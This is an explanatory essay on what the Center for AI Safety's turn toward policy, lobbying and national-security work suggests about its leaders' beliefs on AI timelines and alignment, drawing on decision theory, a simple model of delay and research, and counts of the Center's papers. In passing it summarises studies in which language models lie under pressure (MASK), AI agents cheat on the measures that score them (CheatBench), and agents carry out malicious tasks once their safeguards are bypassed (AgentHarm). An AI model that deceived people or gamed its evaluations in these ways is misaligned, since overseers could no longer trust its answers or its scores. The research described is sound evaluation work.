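# What the Center for AI Safety's Turn to State Strategy Implies About AI Timelines and the Difficulty of Alignment

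## The Center for AI Safety and its move into national security

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organization in San Francisco that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, from AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure to human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, founded it in 2022 after a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and still directs it. CAIS began by doing technical research and giving other researchers the computing power, money and training to work on AI safety. Over the following years, Hendrycks and his colleagues also proposed a way for states to deter one another from racing to build the most powerful AI, pressed for tighter control of AI chips, and sponsored legislation. In June 2026 they announced a new institute in Washington, D.C., to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

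State strategy here means work intended to change what governments do about AI. When machine learning researchers put growing effort into it, an observer may reasonably suspect that they have lost faith in technical work because they expect dangerous AI soon and doubt that anyone will know how to control it by then. This suspicion combines several beliefs, and a person can hold some without the others.

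### Alignment, timelines and tractability

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One example is MASK, a test of honesty in language models that CAIS and the data company Scale AI presented in March 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the researchers asked a model a neutral factual question to establish what it treats as true, then gave it a prompt that pushed it toward a falsehood, and compared the two answers. None of the 30 models stayed honest in more than half of the cases. Larger models got more facts right but were no more honest. The researchers also tried instructing the models to be honest and changing their internal representations, but neither fully solved the problem.

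Alignment is only a part of AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page lists a 2021 roadmap by Hendrycks and three co-authors, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sets out four problems for machine learning researchers: making systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems, and reducing hazards in deployment. It uses the term "alignment" only for steering. A researcher could therefore give up alignment in that sense and still do only technical work.

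A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI capability will arrive. Someone might give a 20% chance that it arrives before 2028 and a 50% chance that it arrives before 2032. The level matters as much as the date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches the range of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities, while superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could be dangerous before it reached either level, for instance by helping a terrorist group engineer a pathogen.

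Tractability is how much progress on a problem each added unit of effort produces. It makes sense only for a specific problem and period, such as alignment research over the next three years. It also differs from difficulty. Cancer is a very hard problem, but one more well-chosen drug trial may lead to a good deal of progress against it.

People often conflate three claims: that dangerous AI is near, that alignment is hard, and that alignment will not be ready in time. The first is only about when dangerous AI will arrive. The second is about how much work remains, whatever the date. The third compares T, the year dangerous AI arrives, with R, the year developers both have adequate alignment methods and use them. The claim is that R probably falls after T.

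Expecting dangerous AI soon is different from expecting alignment to be late. For example, someone might expect dangerous AI in three years but think adequate alignment will be ready in two. Someone else might think dangerous AI is thirty years away and still expect alignment to be late, because they think it will take fifty.

R can also slip because companies in a hurry don't adopt a method that already works. Hendrycks has been concerned about this for years. In 2023 he told TIME, "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor." Someone with that worry could be fairly hopeful about the technical problem and still expect alignment to come too late.

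### From a research group to a Washington institute

The Center's early work was largely technical. The guiding principles on its *Research Projects* page commit its researchers to "strive to solve the technical challenge at the heart of AI safety" and rule out research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. According to its *Compute Cluster* page, the Center also provides free time on a cluster of 80 Nvidia A100 GPUs to people outside the AI companies, who often cannot afford to run large models. The cluster is the clearest example of the Center's field-building, which also includes funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions.

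In May 2023 the Center became widely known for a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and they put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the purpose was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders had signed by the time TIME profiled Hendrycks that year, and the number has since passed 700. They include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People with very different timelines could sign, since the sentence doesn't commit them to a date or to a view of how hard alignment is.

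Hendrycks was concerned about rival states well over a year before the strategy paper that made this concern famous. He had become safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar a year, but he told TIME that the corporate labs were "potentially a bit of a distraction". He thought the most dangerous competition would come once militaries grasped what AI meant for national security. He predicted that an international arms race would carry an 80% chance of a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. That figure is conditional on a race and does not estimate when one would start.

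The Center gained a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in the same year. The Action Fund was formed in July 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings. CAIS is a 501(c)(3) organization, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), and US tax law allows such charities only a limited amount of lobbying. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby for its cause without that limit.

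The Action Fund's first large campaign was for a California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis lists the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as its sponsors. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to draft it. The bill covered only the largest models, with a threshold at its introduction of 10^26 computing operations in training. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that training on this scale would cost over $100 million and was well beyond any system then in existence. Developers of such models would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, put safeguards in place and secure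 them against theft. The state's attorney general could have sued negligent developers.

A law of this kind depends on technical methods, because a duty to test a model is only as useful as the tests. It is best understood as a way to force the adoption of those methods. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people could support the bill without finding runaway AI plausible, since hackers and hostile states might use AI to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons.

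The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

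### Deterrence, chips and the strategy paper

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They treat superintelligence as a matter of national security and recommend that states deter dangerous AI projects, keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and compete in chips and military AI. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" and urged policymakers to put it into effect.

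The paper's best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. A state that built superintelligence would threaten its rivals if it kept control and everyone if it lost control, so rivals would have reason to disrupt the project early, for example by cyberattack. MAIM is modeled on nuclear deterrence. If every government expects its bid to be sabotaged, none has much to gain from making one.

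Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers and rogue actors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, a registry of cutting-edge chips, and hardware that disables chips in countries not authorized to have them.

The legislative work now goes well beyond bills like SB 1047. The Action Fund lobbies for federal money for American chip factories, legal protection for whistleblowers, and rules requiring providers of advanced models to report who their customers are. It says its purpose is to maintain US leadership in AI and protect against AI-related threats to national security. Very little of this agenda concerns how to make a model do what its developers intend. But CAIS presented the strategy paper and reported the MASK results in the same newsletter issue, so it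 was pursuing both lines of work at once.

### The Frontier Security Institute and after

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced a new president and a new institute on June 2, 2026 (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). The president, Devin Kim, is an engineer who led work at xAI on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training. Kim's duties include leading the Center's research and its dealings with policymakers and national security officials. Kim's background and research duties suggest that the appointment is not a retreat from technical work.

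The Frontier Security Institute is a clearer step toward the state. CAIS founded it as a "translation layer" between the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, spent 23 years as a Navy officer and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, was once acting Secretary of Commerce. Its first topics were how to secure advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states. Hendrycks explained the decision by saying that "frontier AI is now a national security technology". In July the institute named 14 fellows, several of them former CIA analysts or wargame designers, to support its assessments, wargames and briefings.

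Much of the Institute's stated purpose is to help the US government use AI well, which is a different aim from slowing AI down or controlling it. Someone could favor such an institute whether their AI timeline was three years or twenty.

Hendrycks has since gone further. On November 18, 2026, at a *New York Times* conference, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), he said that he used to favor narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years, and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He gave political reasons, citing what companies had obstructed and what voters would now support, and a person can reach that conclusion without changing their mind about alignment.

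It is also unclear how far the Center has moved. In November 2026 its home page still described it as a "research and field-building nonprofit", and in September its researchers had released CheatBench, a test of how often AI agents game the measure that scores them. On the home page, Hendrycks says that "preventing extreme risks from AI requires more than just technical work". He is claiming that technical work is insufficient, which is much weaker than claiming it is hopeless or too slow. The Center's publications, staff and spending can show whether state strategy has displaced technical research or been added to it. Either way, Hendrycks and his colleagues have chosen to spend scarce time and money on deterrence, chips and lawmaking that could have gone to alignment. What would they have to believe about when dangerous AI will arrive, and about what alignment research can deliver before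 then, for this choice to make sense?

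## How far a change of work reveals a change of belief

Economists and philosophers have long tried to infer what people believe from what they do, especially from the bets they choose. Someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. The philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this approach in an essay published in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it into a full theory of rational choice in 1954.

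The leaders of the Center for AI Safety have in effect bet on state strategy, but that bet may not be a reliable guide to their beliefs. A bet on rain shows how likely someone thinks rain is only if they value the winnings equally whatever the weather, and this condition often fails when the stakes are high.

### Why a choice does not fix a belief

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) describes a political expert who expects a candidate to win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter to her. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and an observer who sees only her bets will conclude that she expects him to lose.

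Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a numerical example of a similar case. A man is paralyzed and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%. But if money would be worth three times as much to her with him well enough to enjoy it with her, then by Tsakas's formula the same indifference means she puts his chance at only 75%.

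In general, how good an option looks to a person depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by how much they care about what happens in it, and their choices reveal only the product. Tsakas shows that any other set of probabilities, as long as none is zero, can explain the same choices if an observer rescales the person's values to match. Savage acknowledged this in a letter to the mathematician Robert Aumann, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

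Two leaders might both leave a research project to work on chip controls, which they think will help only if alignment is late. One puts the chance of that at 80%. The other puts it at 20% but cares four times as much about the harm that would follow. Chip controls are worth the same to both, so nobody could tell from the choice which leader is which. As Baccelli explains, such choices establish beyond doubt only that the person gives some event a probability above zero. For the Center, this means that its leaders do not rule out a future in which state strategy matters, which was already known.

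It is also harder to infer people's beliefs from their choices when they can influence the events in question. A bettor tries to profit from events without changing them, whereas the Center's leaders want to change when dangerous AI arrives and what governments do about it. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) compares the problem to learning an archer's confidence from his bets. If someone offers the archer $100 for missing the target, he can miss on purpose. The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni have argued that a person's influence over events can help to reveal their beliefs, but Baccelli shows that in general it is not enough to identify them. A leader might also take up state work because a donor would pay for it, or because it suited the leader's skills, without any new belief about AI.

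The simplest way around the problem in the literature is to ask people what they believe, though they may not act on their answers. Another is to ask what they would choose if they knew the probabilities. A leader could say, for example, what the Center should work on if dangerous AI were certain to be twenty years away. The answer would show something about the leader's values, and the actual choice would then be better evidence of the leader's beliefs. Baccelli accepts that such answers are not real choices but thinks any complete solution needs them.

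Tsakas's own solution is to find a related question in which the person has no further stake. Suppose that the paralyzed man joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving the real drug, and that his wife does not learn which pill he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill it was, so her bets on it reveal her beliefs without distortion. Suppose those bets imply a 60% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 30% chance if he stays paralyzed. She must then put his overall chance of recovery at two-thirds, because that is the only figure at which the weighted average of 60% and 30% is 50%.

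Nobody can enroll the Center's leaders in such a trial, but an observer can compare their choices between a fast and a slow project of the same kind. Their values should affect both projects about equally, so the comparison is better evidence of what they believe.

### How much one choice should move an observer

A choice can still be evidence for a belief without proving it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer is 50% confident that a leader thinks alignment will be late. The observer also thinks that a leader with this belief has a 60% chance of turning to state strategy, and a leader without it a 40% chance. Out of 100 such leaders, 50 would hold the belief. Of those, 30 would turn to state strategy, as would 20 of the other 50. So 30 of the 50 leaders who make the turn would hold the belief, and the observer's confidence should rise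 from 50% to only 60%.

The result depends on how close 60% and 40% are, and there are good reasons to think they are close. Someone who expects alignment to be ready in time may still worry about terrorists with powerful AI, or about companies that ignore good methods. Someone who expects it to be late may respond by spending every available dollar on research to speed it up. The observer would reach 90% only if the turn were nine times as likely among leaders who hold the belief as among those who do not.

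The deterrence proposal, the chip controls, the California bill SB 1047 and the institute in Washington may all follow from a single decision to work with governments. If they do, together they are little more evidence than one of them would be alone. Six pieces of evidence, each as weak as the turn in the example, would take the observer past 90% if they were independent.

### A simple model of delay and research

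A small model makes it easier to see why people with opposite views of alignment might make the same turn. It is purely illustrative, and none of its numbers are forecasts. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives at a constant rate of λ per year, so that the average wait for it is 1/λ years. A solution, meaning an adequate alignment method, arrives independently at a rate of μ per year. The odds that the solution comes first are μ to λ, which makes the probability

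P(solution first) = μ / (λ + μ).

With a mean wait of 4 years for dangerous AI and 20 years for a solution, λ is 0.25 and μ is 0.05. The odds that the solution comes first are 1 to 5, a probability of 16.7%. If researchers worked twice as fast, or if governments halved the rate at which dangerous AI arrives, the odds would be 2 to 5 and the probability 28.6%.

These percentages depend only on the ratio of the two rates, so they would be the same with mean waits of 40 and 200 years. A leader who prefers delay to research therefore reveals a belief that a given amount of money and effort will slow AI by a larger factor than it will speed up alignment research. We can't tell from this preference whether that leader expects dangerous AI in four years or in forty.

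The preference does not reveal pessimism either. Someone who thinks the solution will probably come first faces the same tradeoff, because doubling μ and halving λ have the same effect on the odds, whatever the odds are to begin with. In the model, the choice between delay and research does not depend on whether dangerous AI is coming soon (a claim about λ) or whether alignment is too slow (a claim about μ compared with λ).

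### Solutions that nobody uses

Even a solution that comes in time helps only if developers and states adopt it. If they do so with probability a, the chance of success is a × μ / (λ + μ). The table shows what happens when a is 0.3 and the mean wait for dangerous AI is 4 years, for someone who expects a solution to take 20 years and someone who expects 4.

| Change | Chance of success if a solution takes 20 years on average | Chance of success if it takes 4 years on average |
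|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Research speed doubles | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Arrival rate of dangerous AI halves | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Adoption doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 | 10.0% | 30.0% |

Doubling adoption (a) always doubles the chance of success, while doubling research speed always raises it by less, because part of the benefit goes to cases in which the solution would have come first anyway. But a cannot exceed 1, so in the 20-year case, once a is above about 0.58, doubling research speed would help more than raising a to 1.

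The two columns show that the person who expects a solution in 4 years, though more optimistic about alignment, has more reason to leave research for work on adoption. If good methods are likely to exist in time, the main danger is that companies won't use them. Campaigning for a law like SB 1047, or worrying about competitive pressure as Hendrycks does, fits this optimism at least as well as it fits despair about alignment.

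### Why the date matters for slow work

So far the arrival date has made no difference to what anyone should do, but it starts to matter once work takes time. The lead time of a project is the time between its start and its first effect on risk. If the lead time is 3 years and the mean wait for dangerous AI is 4 years, there is a 47% chance that the project takes effect before dangerous AI arrives. If the mean wait is 20 years, the chance is 86%. In general, the chance is e^(−L/W), where L is the lead time and W is the mean wait.

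Short timelines therefore weaken the case for all slow work. They count as much against a ten-year treaty negotiation as against a ten-year research program, so a leader whose timeline had shrunk would want to drop both.

Lead times can also decide the choice between delay and research. With mean waits of 4 and 20 years again, and adoption left aside, suppose that researchers could double their speed today, while a law that halves the arrival rate would take three years to have any effect. Faster research would still raise the chance that the solution comes first to 28.6%, but the law would now raise it to only 21.5%. If both mean waits were five times as long, the three-year delay would hardly matter, because the law would raise the chance to 26.6%. So other things being equal, choosing slow political work over quick technical work suggests that a leader has a longer timeline.

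If the mean wait for dangerous AI is 4 years, a project with a one-year lead time has a 78% chance of taking effect before it arrives, and a project with a ten-year lead time has an 8% chance. The slower project would have to do more than nine times as much good as the faster one to be worth choosing. If the mean wait is 20 years, it would have to do only about 1.6 times as much.

### What the literature on timing recommends

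People who work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse) have debated for more than a decade how their work should depend on when they expect a danger to arrive. Some of their advice supports the opposite of what people usually infer from a turn to politics.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that we are nearsighted about distant threats. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety research may later find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have done it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Money, supporters and political influence are more flexible, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Ord recommended building these first and leaving most direct research for later, except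 for research that must go through many stages in sequence.

This advice assumed that roughly human-level AI was a long way off, and Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for it was 2040. A leader who followed the advice by leaving research to build influence in Washington would be acting on the belief that there was still plenty of time.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave more weight to the possibility that AI would come early. The value of extra work on a scenario is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem in it. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more person makes less difference. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity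 Institute in Oxford. Their median estimates were that:

- early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival;
- the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total;
- work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem.

Multiplying the three numbers makes work on early arrival about three times as valuable. Someone with these estimates would still work on early arrival even though they would give it a probability of about 18% (leaving aside the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years).

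Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work today mainly attracts more work later. In that model, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable on the median estimates. So the same beliefs about arrival dates can support opposite choices, depending on whether a person expects to solve problems or to recruit people who will.

Ord has since argued that uncertainty about dates is a reason not to plan around a single year. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord's median date for transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned) is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Ord gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which corresponds to a mean wait of about 22 years in the constant-rate model. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. In an interview recorded in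 July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. Someone with this outlook can start a slow project while taking early arrival very seriously.

Other recent writing distinguishes how likely a timeline is from how much good a person could do if it were right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if fully automated AI research is two to ten years away. It says that people who can work on the problem directly should focus on the shorter end of that range, and funders on the longer end, because large sums take time to spend well. It also says that supporting candidates for state or junior national offices is more valuable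 on longer timelines, because they need years to reach more powerful positions.

Funders face the related question of how fast to spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Because that range is so wide, an observer could infer little about a funder's beliefs from its spending rate without also knowing its other assumptions.

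Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people with identical timelines should specialize differently. Employees of AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high school students on long ones. People who think catastrophe is unlikely may want to focus on short timelines, where most of the remaining danger lies, while those who think it is very likely may want to focus on long ones, because they see little hope otherwise. By this reasoning, someone who despairs about alignment could choose long-term work. Delaney also thinks that US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines. If so, a move to Washington is poor evidence that someone believes in any particular timeline.

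A person might also change work because their field is crowded. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that relatively too much work goes into solving alignment. Someone who agreed could leave alignment research while still expecting the remaining researchers to succeed.

### What a wish for delay assumes

Anyone who wants to slow AI down to avoid a catastrophe has to think the extra time will do some good. In the model, if μ is zero because alignment research never succeeds, halving the arrival rate leaves the chance of success at zero. Delay and research also strengthen each other when the odds are poor. With a mean wait of 4 years for AI's arrival and 20 years for the solution, either halving the arrival rate or doubling μ adds 11.9 percentage points to the chance that the solution comes first. Doing both adds 27.8 points and raises the chance to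 44.4%.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that a government racing other states undermines the research meant to make the race safe. Faster development leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, and competition draws people and AI labor away from safety.

The value of a delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows developers at most a year of delay. Safety research would have to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to this research, it would need at least 17.2 months of a development period that could last no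 more than 30. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) also shows that delay can make things worse. If safety research yields no knowledge and the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, a slower transition only adds months of exposure to them.

Someone who calls for a pause on AI training, as Hendrycks did in November 2026 when he called for an indefinite pause on the largest runs, can still believe that alignment research can succeed. Anyone who wants a pause in order to finish that research must believe this. A call for an indefinite pause is weaker evidence of that belief than a call for a short one, because someone who thought alignment hopeless might want a pause that never ended.

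### Where the model is too simple

Constant rates are the model's least realistic feature. They make dangerous AI more likely to arrive this year than in any later year, whereas most published forecasts rise to a peak a few years out and then decline. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and whose distribution for AI that matches top experts peaked in 2028 but had its median in 2030. With a distribution like that, a two-year project and a four-year project can differ far more than a constant rate suggests.

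The two rates are also linked, because better AI can help with safety research. The progress that brings danger closer may also bring a solution closer. A solution is unlikely to arrive all at once. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge builds up gradually, and a year of research at the usual pace cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. So the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who agreed would oppose slowing down today and support it later, without changing their mind about alignment.

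In the model, one organization can also influence the arrival rate. In Gan's study of competing labs, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and a common rule would extend that to 69 months. If one lab slows down alone, the others slow down only partially. Anyone who accepts this, whatever they think about the speed of alignment research, has a reason to work with governments, which can bind every company at once.

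Finally, the adoption probability, a, probably depends on the race as well. Companies and states under less pressure have more time to use the methods they have, so slowing AI down may raise a as well as lower λ. The model also leaves out terrorism, war and every other danger that would remain if alignment were solved. Each omitted factor is a reason for state strategy that does not require pessimism about alignment, so it brings the 60% and 40% in the Bayesian example closer together.

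### Observations that would tell the beliefs apart

A turn to state strategy is weak evidence of a leader's beliefs by itself, but the details of the turn can be stronger evidence. The table lists what the model predicts for a leader who holds each belief.

| Belief | What the leader would favor | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI is coming soon | Quick projects, both technical and political | Starting work that pays off in ten years |
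| Alignment is too slow, and delay is cheaper than faster research | Pauses, and moving money from research to delay | Putting new money into research instead of delay |
| Companies won't adopt methods that work | Required tests, audits and liability | Political work that leaves companies' safety practices alone |
| Alignment research cannot succeed | A permanent ban, or nothing | Short pauses meant to give researchers time |

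The first belief is the easiest to test because it applies to all kinds of work. If the Center had dropped slow research for equally slow political projects, a shorter timeline could not explain the change by itself. Research and politics would have to differ in some other way, such as their cost or chance of success. The belief must also have come before the change of work to have caused it.

An organization's cuts reveal more about its leaders' beliefs than its additions do. If its budget is growing, it can take up state strategy without giving up any research, and its leaders' view of alignment may not have changed at all. If it closed technical projects it could still afford, that would be much harder to explain unless its leaders had lost some confidence in what those projects could achieve.

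## What the Center's publications, staff and spending show

An organization whose leaders had lost confidence in technical work would probably do less of it. The Center for AI Safety publishes a dated list of its research, and both the Center and its Action Fund file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. These records help show whether the Center gave up technical work for state strategy or took on state strategy as well.

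### Counting the papers

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* page separates technical research, which tests or changes AI systems, from conceptual research, which draws on fields such as safety engineering, philosophy and international relations. The table counts papers by the dates on that page. The 2026 count stops at September 28, so the middle column shows how many technical papers the Center had released by that date in each year.

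| Year | Technical papers | Technical papers by September 28 | Conceptual papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2026 (to September 28) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The Center's technical output did not fall when it went into politics. It released as many technical papers in 2024, the year of the SB 1047 campaign, as in 2023, and more in 2025, the year of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The 2026 count is low next to 2024 and 2025, but it is too early to call this a decline. The Center had released only two technical papers by late September 2023. If papers appeared at random at the average pace of 2023 through 2025, the Center would have three or fewer by late September about 37% of the time.

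Only two of the 15 papers on the list since the start of 2025 are mainly about state strategy. They are *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* (May 2026), which discusses the danger that rivals will induce AI agents to work against the companies and governments that rely on them. Of the other two conceptual papers from this period, one defines AGI and the other proposes an ethics for minds that people can copy, pause or merge.

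The Center's earlier conceptual work also addressed political questions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023) named AI races as one of four main sources of danger, and a survey of AI deception two months later recommended regulation and laws requiring bots to identify themselves.

The list is an imperfect guide to how people at the Center spent their time. A paper by one author counts as much as a paper by several dozen. The list includes 14 papers from before 2022, when Hendrycks founded the Center, and four papers since 2023 that Hendrycks did not co-author. It also omits most of the research that other people did on the Center's computers. According to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile based on tax filings, the compute cluster supported 36 papers in 2023 that were in print or under review. That is six times the number of technical papers the Center itself produced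 that year, though a few papers belong to both groups. The list also omits lobbying, so the counts understate both the Center's political work and its support for technical work.

### Methods and measurement

Several of the Center's best-known papers from 2023 and 2024 propose ways to change a model's behavior. Representation engineering (October 2023) finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then alters them to steer its behavior. Circuit breakers (July 2024) interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Another paper from that summer proposed safeguards for publicly downloadable models, designed to withstand further training by users. The Center's researchers also developed CUT, a method that makes a model worse at answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons while keeping its general abilities.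 They published it with WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measures this knowledge.

The best-known papers since then introduce tests for AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) is a collection of extremely hard questions from many fields, and the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) measures how much remote work AI can do. MASK tests honesty. CheatBench, the most recent, gives AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories, along with opportunities to cheat, such as hidden answers or another agent's submission.

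The Center still publishes work on fixing models as well as measuring them, though the examples above might suggest otherwise. The next table sorts all 23 technical papers since 2023 by their main contribution, based on titles and abstracts. A few could reasonably go in another column.

| Year | New methods | Methods and measurement together | Tests, attacks and other evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
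| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2026 (to September 28) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every year, the Center has released two or three papers that introduce a new method, but in 2025 it released more tests than before. Evaluation already made up at least half of its technical output before 2025. In 2024, for example, it listed AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out 110 malicious tasks, including fraud and cybercrime, and whether they can still do them competently after a user has bypassed their safeguards.

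The purpose of the methods has changed more clearly. Those from 2023 and 2024 mostly protect models against misuse or make them more honest. The two from 2026 have other goals, and neither would do much to control a dangerous AI. One trains models to be more consistent on political topics, so that they don't covertly favor one side. The other is a set of inputs, called "euphorics", that raise a model's wellbeing as the researchers measure it.

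The 2025 methods are closer to the older work. *Utility Engineering* studies the values that models develop and how to control them, and *Safety Pretraining* tries to make models safe from the first stage of training, though Hendrycks did not co-write it. The Center's topic labels show a similar trend. It filed four papers under "robustness" in 2023, three in 2024, one in 2025 and none so far in 2026, although two of that year's three papers have no topic label.

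The Center has also changed what it measures. Four of its eight technical papers in 2025 test how capable models are and have little direct bearing on how safely they behave. These are *Humanity's Last Exam*, the *Remote Labor Index*, a virology test, and EnigmaEval, a collection of long puzzles. The Center labels three of the four "capability benchmarks", a label it had not used in the previous two years. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) also concerns capability, and uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to measure how close an AI system comes to AGI.

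People who want to know when dangerous AI will arrive need measures like these, so the Center's interest in them suggests that its leaders care a great deal about timelines. It does not show what their timelines are, because someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who is unsure whether it will take three or thirty would both want a good way to track progress.

### Possible reasons for more measurement

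The Center's researchers kept developing and testing alignment methods in 2025, which suggests that its leaders had not lost faith in them. MASK tested representation engineering, the Center's own method from 2023, as a way to make models more honest, and reported that simple methods of this kind can help. CheatBench is harder to interpret, because a developer could use it to find out whether a new training method reduces cheating, and a campaigner could use it to argue that companies can't control their agents.

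A division of labor would explain the record about as well. AI companies and universities have far more people to work on methods than the Center does. An independent nonprofit has an advantage in testing, because companies have a reason to be lenient when they grade their own models. In a small organization, the mix of papers also depends on a few people. Andy Zou was the lead author of the representation engineering paper and a 2023 paper on attacks that work against many models. Zou co-authored two of the Center's papers in 2025 and none in 2026.

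Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI, is a co-author of WMDP, *Humanity's Last Exam* and the *Remote Labor Index*. Partnering with Scale AI, a data company, makes it easier for the Center to build large tests, whatever its leaders think about alignment.

The Center may also want results that policymakers can use. A legislator can understand a model's score on a virology exam, or the share of remote jobs it can complete, more easily than a new way to alter a model's internal activity. When the Center for AI Safety announced Josué Estrada, formerly of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, as its chief operating officer, it described its research on honesty and deception in the same item as *Superintelligence Strategy* and reported "growing alliances with policymakers". But this motive can't explain all of the Center's research, since Congress has no obvious use for EnigmaEval's puzzles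 or for MoReBench, a 2025 test of how models reason about moral questions.

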